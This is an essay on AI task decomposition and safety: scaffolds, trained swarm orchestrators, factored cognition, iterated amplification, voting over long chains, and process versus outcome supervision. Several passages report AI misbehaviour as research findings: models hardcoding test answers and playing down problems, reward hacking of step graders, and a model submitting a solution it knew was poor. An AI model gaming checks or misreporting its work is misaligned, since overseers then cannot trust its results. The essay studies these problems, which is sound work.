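End-to-end training is joint optimisation, so premise 4 of the safety argument, the absence of joint optimisation, does not hold for a model trained this way. Changing the scaffold cannot restore that premise, because it does not remove what training has already put into the weights.

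### What a hand-built scaffold still adds

If the model now does the work the scaffold used to do, elaborate scaffolds should no longer help much. In tests from early 2026, METR compared its two general scaffolds with two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had tuned for their own models.

ReAct, the simplest of the four, is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe, METR's other scaffold, divides the work before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare the proposals, and the code carries out the highest-rated one. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start sub-agents to search code or plan next steps. Both commercial products have far more elaborate prompts.

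METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, or between GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It compared them using bootstrapping, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

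One failure in these tests resembles the rigidity of the ten-call chain. Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan, found only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's tester suspected a strong drive to tick items off a list.

The comparison is limited because the commercial scaffolds are designed for occasional human input, which METR's tasks don't provide, and because the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences. Triframe is also itself composed, with separate roles for proposing and judging. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with it than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. The tests suggest that, for two leading models, a great deal of commercial engineering added little to a loop that a programmer could write in an afternoon, but they don't show that structure is useless.

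When a scaffold raises a model's scores, it may be because the scaffold suits habits the model learned in training, without any person dividing the reasoning into steps. Such a scaffold can improve performance without making the model's reasoning any easier to inspect.

### Swarms under a trained orchestrator

Since 2026 some systems have looked composed again. *Kimi K2.5*, the Moonshot AI model that runs sub-agents in parallel, is the best-documented case. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test for such systems, defines an agent swarm as an orchestrator that plans a task, creates sub-agents while the task is running, lets them work at the same time and combines their reports. For each sub-agent i the orchestrator chooses four things:

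- rᵢ, its role;
- mᵢ, the model that runs it;
- τᵢ, its tools, a subset of all the tools available, U;
- cᵢ, the subtask and the information it receives.

In the iron review, a programmer decided all of these before the run. A swarm's orchestrator might also assign one sub-agent to each paper, then find the point about anaemia and create three more to look into it.

Moonshot AI trained its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this research, found no other industrial system whose makers had explicitly disclosed such training. It reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. The company's product material gives figures of 300 and 4,000 for the next version, K2.6, but the survey does not treat these as evidence about training.

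According to Moonshot AI's announcement, orchestrators fell back on doing everything in sequence instead of delegating, so the company added a reward for parallel work early in training and later phased it out. It also counted "critical steps" during training, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent, added up across stages. If three sub-agents in one stage take 4, 6 and 20 steps, they add 20 to the count rather than 30. Creating idle sub-agents does not lower the count.

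The sub-agents' weights stayed fixed while the orchestrator learned. The orchestrator could find which instructions worked best on them, but they could not adapt to it. This matters for safety because it leaves less room for a private code between them than training both sides together would. Still, a single score shaped every decision about how to split the work, assign it and combine the results. The sub-agents also came from the same line of models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

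Some protections remain in this form. A sub-agent sees only the information it is given, and its working memory ends with its subtask. Messages pass through code that can log them. People still define U, and the code can enforce rules that training will not change, such as one that bars any sub-agent from accessing both private files and the internet. Such a rule works equally well whether a programmer or a model designed the decomposition.

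People no longer know the structure before the run. A reviewer can study the ten prompts of the iron review in advance and check whether they cover the question. With a swarm, the reviewer has to wait for the log, and at one minute per step, a log of 4,000 steps takes about 67 hours to read. The training also rewarded the orchestrator for correct results and speed, but not for splits that a person can judge. A subtask can help with both correctness and speed while making little sense on its own.

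### The fixed workflows that remain

Many products still run on fixed workflows of short calls. A company that wants to process invoices can have one call extract the amount, another compare it with the order, and ordinary code send any mismatch to a clerk. The company knows the cost of processing each invoice in advance and can test each step separately. It would gain very little from a trained agent that might choose a different route every time. Work like this splits trivially into independent pieces, so METR deliberately excludes it from its horizon measurements. The horizons are also little guide to the reliability this work needs. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

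AI companies' internal figures also make trained agents look less dominant than the benchmarks do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen, its November figures were more mixed. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

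Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do in practice. He calculates that a reconstructed 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. By his calculation, agents reach 80 percent reliability on real work only for tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, both shorter than the 15 minutes Ought gave its human workers.

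The comparison is less certain than its precision suggests. The 26.7-hour figure is an estimate converted from scores on a general index of AI ability, not a METR measurement. Naam himself addresses the objections that Anthropic's models may be far ahead and that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. But these doubts can't easily explain so wide a gap, and METR's own tests on messier work point in the same direction. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

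Models' low reliability on messy work is a good reason to keep steps short and let people check them. It gives less support to the old safety argument, because short calls now usually run on models trained on long tasks. A call that checks one invoice has little information, no memory and no power to act, but it may run on the same weights used elsewhere to plan and debug for hours.

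## Factored cognition: splitting hard thinking into independent pieces

Whether short calls can do difficult work is a separate question from whether they are safe. Ought studied the first question as factored cognition. Presenting the project in 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller defined factored cognition as whether, and how, people can break complex cognitive tasks into "relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces". He added that this is not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if tasks can be broken up this way, somebody still has to build an aligned system out of the pieces.

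Stuhlmüller asked whether, for essentially all important tasks, many short pieces of work can achieve what one person does by thinking for a long time. He also asked whether enough of these short pieces could match or beat every other systematic way of solving problems.

According to CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, it should be possible to keep splitting a problem until each piece is easy, solve each piece independently, and combine the results into a solution to the original problem. These conditions are demanding, and most of the difficulties below come from pieces that are easy enough but not independent.

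### One question as a tree

Each worker in Ought's 2018 design has an isolated workspace and can write notes, ask a subquestion or reply. A different worker answers each subquestion in the same way, and may split it again. The first worker then combines the answers. Workers share long documents as pointers, which are references they can open or pass on without reading the text.

Suppose someone asks whether Maria should take iron tablets for her tiredness, and attaches her blood test and a list of her medicines. The tree might look like this, with invented answers:

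- Should Maria take iron tablets for her tiredness?
  - Is Maria short of iron? *Yes, slightly.*
    - What level of ferritin, the protein that stores iron, does this blood test report? *12.*
    - What is the lowest ferritin level that this laboratory counts as normal? *15.*
  - Do iron tablets reduce tiredness in people who are slightly short of iron? *Probably, by a modest amount.*
    - Which trials have tested this? *These four.*
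    - What did this trial find? *(One worker for each trial.)*
  - Does any medicine on this list interact with iron? *Yes, the thyroid tablets. Take them several hours apart.*

The worker at the top first asks about Maria's iron level, then words the next question based on the answer. The programmer's fixed chain of ten calls could not adapt its questions this way. The worker who reads "12" off the blood test doesn't know that anyone is tired.

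Because of that isolation, the system can miss important information even when every step is sound. Thyroid tablets suggest an underactive thyroid, which is a common cause of tiredness. But the worker who found the tablets was asked only about interactions with iron, and answered correctly. The worker at the top never opened the list, so it missed the most useful clue in the file.

Trees also grow quickly. If every question leads to ten subquestions, a tree with five levels below the top has 111,111 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about 27,800 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. Ought accepted such numbers because it expected machine learning to replace most of the tree.

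### Amplification and HCH

Paul Christiano had already described the limiting case of such a tree. In his example, a man called Hugh can consult a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgment, and said he did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as the learning systems used to build them.

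Nobody can run an infinite tree, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to approximate one by training, called *iterated amplification*:

1. A person H receives a question and asks several subquestions. The current model X answers them, and H combines the answers. Christiano and his co-authors write this team as Amplify^H(X).
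2. X is trained to predict the team's final answers directly.
3. H starts again with the improved X as assistant.

At first X answers at random, so H can solve only what H could solve alone. Once X has learned to answer those easy questions, H can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones. If H asks two subquestions each time and X learns to copy the team faithfully in every round of training, then after *n* rounds X stands in for a tree of roughly 2^*n* workers.

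The 2018 experiments tried this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. Small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learned the tasks almost as fast as networks trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of sample decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

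Amplification also makes the finished system harder to inspect, because the tree exists only during training. The finished model answers in one go, and Christiano and his co-authors expected that it would generally not follow the steps used to train it. They considered this an advantage, since solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. But it means that people check the reasoning used to train the model rather than the deployed model's own reasoning. Stuhlmüller thought developers would need tools for looking inside the trained network to compensate for this.

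### People in the workspaces

Ought first ran experiments in which participants split up questions, then ones in which they judged an expert's argument piece by piece. Ought (2020) reported one of these later tests, based on Roger Ebert's film reviews.

An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

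The analysis covered 2,722 judgments of 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the system accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones. That result overstates the method's accuracy because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. Under a simpler rule, which accepted a claim if the 25th-percentile judgment exceeded 50 percent, the system accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether two levels of argument worked better than one.

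The individual failures are more informative than the totals. In one, the false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence against the claim was spread across the review, so no 200-character quotation contained enough of it to correct the impression. In 8 of the 9 wrongly accepted arguments, judges failed to notice that some evidence was missing, which is hard to point out in a rebuttal made only of quotations.

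An earlier experiment, run in autumn 2018, tested people who worked one after another. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes the experiment, and LessWrong's index of writing about Ought dates this account to July 2020. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared page of notes to someone new.

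The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Notes sometimes ran to ten pages, so a player could spend a whole turn reading them. In the longest relay, a mistake in one line of code persisted to the last of 41 players. Players made progress most easily when the previous player had left a clear next step that made sense without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

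The relay is weak evidence against factored cognition because the players had little practice, nobody carefully compared them with people working alone, and a queue with shared notes is quite different from a tree of separate questions. The relay does show how much of a short turn people can spend working out what the others have done.

### The bureaucracy objection

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole approach in what he called a one-sided rant. He wrote that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, and that organisations fail because coordination and good interfaces between people are scarce. In his view, HCH's members wouldn't solve this by sincerely wanting to help, as its defenders say they all would, because most real bureaucrats sincerely want to help too.

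Wentworth uses the example of a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. If they could split the problem cleanly, they would do as well as an owner who is also an expert in contract law. Wentworth expects the expert owner to write a much better contract, and he points out that firms have had a financial incentive to close that gap for centuries.

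He raised a further danger in the discussion that followed. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and send back an urgent message with a persuasive argument. Workers pass persuasive messages further up the tree than dull ones, whether or not they are true. In an enormous tree, whatever reaches the top has been selected for persuasiveness many times, even if every worker is honest.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that models differ from office staff. Copies of one model trained to do a task would have less reason to play politics. Designers could also work out an elaborate protocol for cooperation once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train its people one by one. Wentworth accepted the second point and said proposals should therefore be built around such protocols and tested on people. Shah was already cautious before the relay began,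 predicting that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as for a person working alone.

Wei Dai objected that economists attribute organisations' inefficiencies to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one model would not have. Wentworth thought that much of the trouble would remain, because people with the same goal still have to find out how much their choices burden each other. Another participant in the discussion supported him with an example from the pandemic, when his housemates trusted one another completely but still spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They stopped when they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

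The debate also suggested which tasks are hard to split. Wentworth granted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. Engineering design is harder to divide. One participant recalled projects where the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which only someone who understood both would notice. The thyroid tablets and the film review are similar because the importance of each fact depends on facts held elsewhere. Learning is also hard to split, as Stuhlmüller himself had noted in 2018. A reader who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on concepts built up over weeks, and nobody knows how to convey those in a 15-minute workspace.

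Examples from human organisations can't settle the matter, because each side can always find another one. Wentworth's more useful criticism is that the successful demonstrations used tasks that were easy to split and relied on researchers to write the splits. He also noted that a safety strategy built on decomposition only works if nearly every subproblem can be split, because a single one that can't may block the rest. Experiments with models provide evidence about both claims.

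### Early experiments with models

The early experiments fit Wentworth's description. EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, where the correct way to split the problem is obvious. The model solved 15 percent of the simplest problems when asked directly and 66 percent when it worked through them in separate steps. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 1.6 and 17 percent. Decomposition helped a great deal, but the model still lost most of its accuracy as the chain of steps got longer.

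In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, a task closer to real work. A fixed rule cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People could judge each stage quickly without having read the book. The results were sensible, but matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 percent of books. This is not surprising, because the model shortened each section without knowing how the story ended, and may have dropped details that mattered later, such as a revolver mentioned in chapter two.

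In 2023, Reppert and colleagues at Ought improved decompositions for questions about scientific papers by finding and repairing the step that had gone wrong. The same year, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer subquestions in separate contexts, and found that its written reasoning became a more faithful account of how it reached its answers.

### The arithmetic of long chains

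Long chains fail mainly because small errors add up. If a task has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

Decomposition offers a remedy that one long run does not, because the scaffold can repeat each step and take a vote. With three votes a step fails only if at least two are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability of that is

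3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

and the whole task now succeeds about 99.7 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of the errors are shared, so that all three votes are wrong together on one step in 10,000. Voting can't remove these errors, so even a hundred voters would get through 1,000 steps at most 0.9999^1000, or 90.5 percent, of the time. With three voters, the remaining errors lower this to about 90 percent. Over 10,000 steps, three votes give 97 percent success if all errors are independent but only 36 percent if a tenth are shared.

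### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) applied this remedy on a very large scale. The group, from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Models working in a single run had managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed.

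Each call in the new system made one move. It received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each step the scaffold collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

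1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of 1,048,575. With *p* at 0.999, accepting the first answer (*k* = 1) gives practically no chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes.

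The same theory explains why the steps have to be so small. If each call makes *m* moves, two attempts agree only when all *m* moves match, and the expected cost rises by a factor of about 1/*p*^(*m*−1). At the same value of *p*, using 1,000-move calls costs 2.7 times as much as using single-move calls, and using 10,000-move calls costs about 22,000 times as much.

Meyerson and his co-authors set *k* to 3, used the small model GPT-4.1 mini and solved the puzzle without an error. This is the best evidence so far for the old hypothesis that many weak models, well arranged, can do what a stronger one cannot. They argue that such an arrangement would also be safer, for reasons similar to those for keeping each call narrow.

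The errors were not quite independent, however. In a preliminary check, two runs over the same 10,000 random steps never failed on the same step, but the sample could have missed rare hard ones. If one step in 5,000 were consistently hard, a sample of that size would include none of them about one time in seven, and the full puzzle would contain about 200. The full run turned up a few odd steps, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. The system threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This removed many cases in which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues think such filtering may be critical for long tasks.

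*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) connects the run to the theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send data reliably over noisy lines. Its analysis excludes systems in which models argue with one another, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Moves in a puzzle are easier to handle because two votes can be checked for an exact match.

### Hard steps

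Four months later, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed the limits of voting with a simpler-looking puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. A solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With one isolated call per move, OpenAI's o4-mini could not get beyond *n* = 11, which takes only 143 moves.

In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's chance of error stayed at or below 8 percent on every step. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50 percent on a few. On those few steps, voting makes an error more likely. By Meyerson's formula, a model that is right 40 percent of the time falls to 23 percent when the scaffold requires a lead of three votes. A later isolated call can't correct the error either, because it receives the wrong position and has no record of how it came about.

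Pushkin and Abbé's remedy restores some of the context that decomposition removes. When votes on a step disagree, the scaffold has the model play eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from recent ones, and tallies the answers these longer attempts give for the disputed move. A wrong move often soon leads to a contradiction that the model can notice. With this method, o4-mini reached *n* = 13, or 195 moves. But the check only runs when votes disagree, so if every vote on a step is wrong in the same way, the scaffold accepts the wrong answer.

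Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models could help. This would make a composed system somewhat more complicated, but it is the most direct way to address errors that copies of a single model share.

The puzzle is a small example of Wentworth's warning that one hard subproblem can block all the rest. A few bad steps out of fewer than 200 were enough to do this, and nothing in the other steps showed which ones were bad.

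Mistakes can also depend on earlier mistakes, which gives decomposition an advantage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorted 6,967 mistakes made by agents on long tasks. One wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent they never detected it. A survey of such agents, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. When each call receives only the current position, it at least isn't exposed to the earlier reasoning that led the agent astray. In tests on the two puzzles, isolated steps generally beat both a single long run and a run with occasional restarts, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts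 on the larger versions of the puzzles.

### Who finds the split

In both puzzles the researchers wrote the strategy into the prompt. Meyerson and his co-authors did so deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the million-step run demonstrates reliability rather than ingenuity. The team also began work on the harder problem of devising a plan, using a system in which some calls propose ways to split a task, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest parts. They describe its first results, on multiplying long numbers, as promising.

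*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves the split to the model. Its scaffold stores the user's input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only a short description of the input. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a model on any number of the pieces. The input can therefore be far longer than the context window.

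The gains were largest on tasks that require looking at nearly all of the input. On one test, which asks for facts about pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 58.0 with one level of calls to a smaller model, and 76.0 with three levels. On questions about 1,000 documents totaling at least 6 million tokens, the system scored 91.3, but a version that could write code and make no further calls scored 88.0. Most of that improvement came from keeping the text outside the context window, and decomposition added little. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, did best on questions about computer code when it made no calls, partly because its programming mistakes multiplied with each level.

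Theory suggests that deep trees are worth having. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) compares what different designs could compute in principle if the context may grow only polynomially with the problem's size. A single run can solve only problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Recursion without a fixed limit on depth can also solve problems that need exponential time, but recursion with a fixed number of levels has no advantage over one context that the system summarises as it fills. Stuhlmüller noted in 2018 that Ought's trees could carry out any algorithm, so if they failed on a problem, it would be because a group of short-term workers couldn't come up with the right one.

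The clearest measurement of that difficulty comes from LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interlocking parts, on which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2:

| | Model alone | Recursive, own splits | Recursive, with hints on splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
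| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In logic and chess, the model split the problems well enough on its own. In mathematics and computer science, the recursive system did far worse than the plain model until the researchers told it how to split the problems, and then it did somewhat better. Newer models may need fewer hints. Fine-tuning a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive work from unrelated tasks also improved its performance by a median of 28 percent, though people then no longer design how the problems are split.

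The case for decomposition is therefore strong when somebody already knows the plan and can recognise when two answers agree. Decomposition then makes weak models reliable over very long tasks, as long as they don't consistently fail at any one step. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended thinking. The study of agents' mistakes found that failures usually began with errors in reasoning and planning rather than in execution, and voting on small steps does little to fix a bad plan. None of these experiments attempted Stuhlmüller's 2018 test, in which workers with 15 minutes each would have to solve an exercise from the middle of a textbook that none of them had read.

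## Supervising the process instead of the outcome

Developers who split a task into pieces must still decide whether to train the models that do the pieces by outcome supervision or by process supervision. In Ought's April 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for judging the steps. They described a spectrum of AI systems. At one end, people understand how the system divides up its task and supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the other, training adjusts the whole system to improve its final results.

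MuZero is at the outcome-based end of the spectrum, although its three networks look modular in a diagram. Ought added that any neural network is outcome-based to some extent, since each layer uses whatever weights make the whole network work well. The choice between process and outcome supervision is therefore mostly about how people train and combine networks.

A search engine could sit anywhere on the spectrum. In the outcome-based version, developers train a network to match queries to documents, adjusting it until users rate the results highly. In a process-based version, they first write down how a careful person would judge a search result, with questions such as whether the author is an expert in the field and whether other trustworthy pages link to it. They then train a separate network to answer each question. An intermediate version keeps these networks but uses the ratings to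 set how much each answer counts. Each network still answers its original question, which would no longer be true if developers also used the ratings to retrain the networks.

People often trust a process without seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules well.

### Three meanings of one phrase

"Process-based" soon came to mean three different things:

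- An architecture of understood parts. This was Ought's main proposal. It limits how much computation happens where nobody can follow it.
- Step rewards. A grader scores each step of a model's written reasoning, and training makes high-scoring steps more likely. The model itself can be as large and opaque as any other.
- Foresight rewards. An overseer scores a proposed action by how useful it looks in advance, and training never takes into account what the action led to.

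Ought's essay already included the idea of judging decisions before their outcomes are known. Its process-based business adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, while its outcome-based adviser learns from profits. But a supervisor can reward a decision this way without understanding the steps that produced it. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gives the example of an AI that brainstorms for five hours, unseen by anyone, and then proposes to send an email. Under the version he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, this still counts as process-based supervision if the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours. The unseen brainstorming would not fit an architecture meant to limit hidden computation.

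### Tasks without results, and results that invite gaming

One of Ought's two arguments for supervising process concerns what AI will be good at. Developers can easily measure whether a video keeps people watching, whether a short conversation persuades someone, or what happens 30 minutes after an action. Measuring the consequences of a vaccine or a policy over 30 years is difficult or impossible. Ought argued that outcome supervision will therefore improve AI fastest at persuasion and new technology, and more slowly at the planning and policy work that society needs to cope with them. If people can break a long task into short steps that make sense independently, they can supervise the steps without waiting decades for the outcome. The argument therefore depends on factored cognition, the idea that long tasks can be broken down this way.

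The other argument for supervising the process is about safety. Nobody can write down a measure that captures "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use substitutes that can't fully distinguish what is good from what seems good. For a sufficiently capable system, corrupting a sensor or an institution may be easier than doing the task. If training never uses results, the system has no measure of results to game.

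*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a more ordinary example. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction may steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead scores each action by itself, a later change in preferences doesn't affect that action's score, so training doesn't favour causing the change.

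The worry about gaming has proved well founded. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely hardcode answers to test cases, train on test data and play down problems. OpenAI now studies this as *reward-seeking*, which means pursuing what the grader rewards rather than what the designers intended. But supervising the process is a less complete remedy than Ought's phrase "safety by construction" suggests, because a model can also learn to game whoever judges the steps, by writing steps that only look sound.

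### Two attractors

Ought expected both process-based and outcome-based systems to be *attractors*, states that developers find hard to leave. Developers are drawn to outcome-based systems because end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure.

Explaining why a process-based system would stay process-based takes a more elaborate story. Suppose one component of an advanced process-based system proposes changing some weights because this raises the overall score. Another component, which checks the reasons given for every proposal, finds that the change would make the components' roles less distinct and rejects it, so the system stays readable.

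Ought conceded that this made the basin of attraction around process look much narrower. The mechanism protects only individual systems, and it relies on a fairly sharp distinction between components with and without a clear role.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the forum version, doubted even the narrow basin. He wrote that an evaluator that insisted on clear roles would work, but questioned why the system's maintainers would include one when they'd be under strong pressure to optimise for results. Another commenter replied that a system optimised only on its training cases may misbehave in new ones, which is a serious concern for maintainers even if they don't care about catastrophes. That is a reason to test a system widely, but it doesn't obviously require readable parts.

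Vendrov thought modular systems were more likely to win because they are cheaper. A robot arm maker could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network. Many products could share the cost of training the general networks.

He also questioned whether process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. If he knew what outcome a machine learning system had been optimised for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of handwritten code. Both would fail on some carefully chosen inputs, but developers could probably find these automatically for the learned system and guard against them. Human supervision might therefore be more useful for specifying the outcome.

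This is a strong objection to large composed systems, whose calls may interact in ways that are hard to follow even if each call is clear. It is weaker for the tasks in Ought's first argument. Nobody can train on the result of a 30-year policy until the 30 years are over, however carefully they specify the right result. Vendrov's comparison also assumes that the learned system pursues the outcome it was optimised for, and reward hacking makes that assumption less safe.

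### Grading each step of a solution

Researchers tested step rewards mainly in mathematics, where people can check both the steps and the answer. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision, using school-level word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. They counted wrong final answers and estimated how often solutions with the right answer contained reasoning mistakes.

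Some versions of the model learned only from whether their final answers were right, while others learned to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose among these solutions by taking the most common answer or by using a *reward model*, a second model trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model learns from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct.

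| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

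The kind of training had little effect on the answers but a larger effect on the reasoning. In one example selected for its bad reasoning, a model trained on final answers was calculating how many masks someone uses in two days, and it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12. The estimates of flawed reasoning are noisy because the human raters often disagreed.

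Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Recognising a sound step was probably easier for the model than solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues warned that this result might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can produce a good result, as when manipulation raises a user's reported satisfaction.

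OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (May 2023) reported tests by Hunter Lightman and colleagues on the harder MATH dataset. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a process reward model and an outcome reward model each picked the solution it ranked highest. The process reward model's choices were right more often, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also worked better, at least in mathematics.

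That comparison used the reward models to choose among finished solutions. A reward model's scoring mistakes do much more harm when it supplies the reward in training, because the model that writes the solutions then learns from them. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained this way began to produce nonsense or unnecessary steps.

A common formula helps to explain the unnecessary steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward for a solution with K steps as

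R = Σₖ γ^(K−k) × rₖ,

where rₖ is the estimated chance that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. With γ = 1 and every rₖ at 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and a ten-step solution earns 9, so padding pays. The 2024 study reduced the problem by clipping the step scores and keeping their total bounded, in tests on fairly small models. The formula also blurs the distinction between process and outcome. A score that predicts the final answer rewards whatever tends to come before correct answers, whether or not the step is sound.

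### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

DeepSeek's R1 made the doubts about step rewards much better known. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons given in the original January 2025 report. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project, but found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a learned model to judge steps led "inevitably" to reward hacking, and retraining that model required additional machinery.

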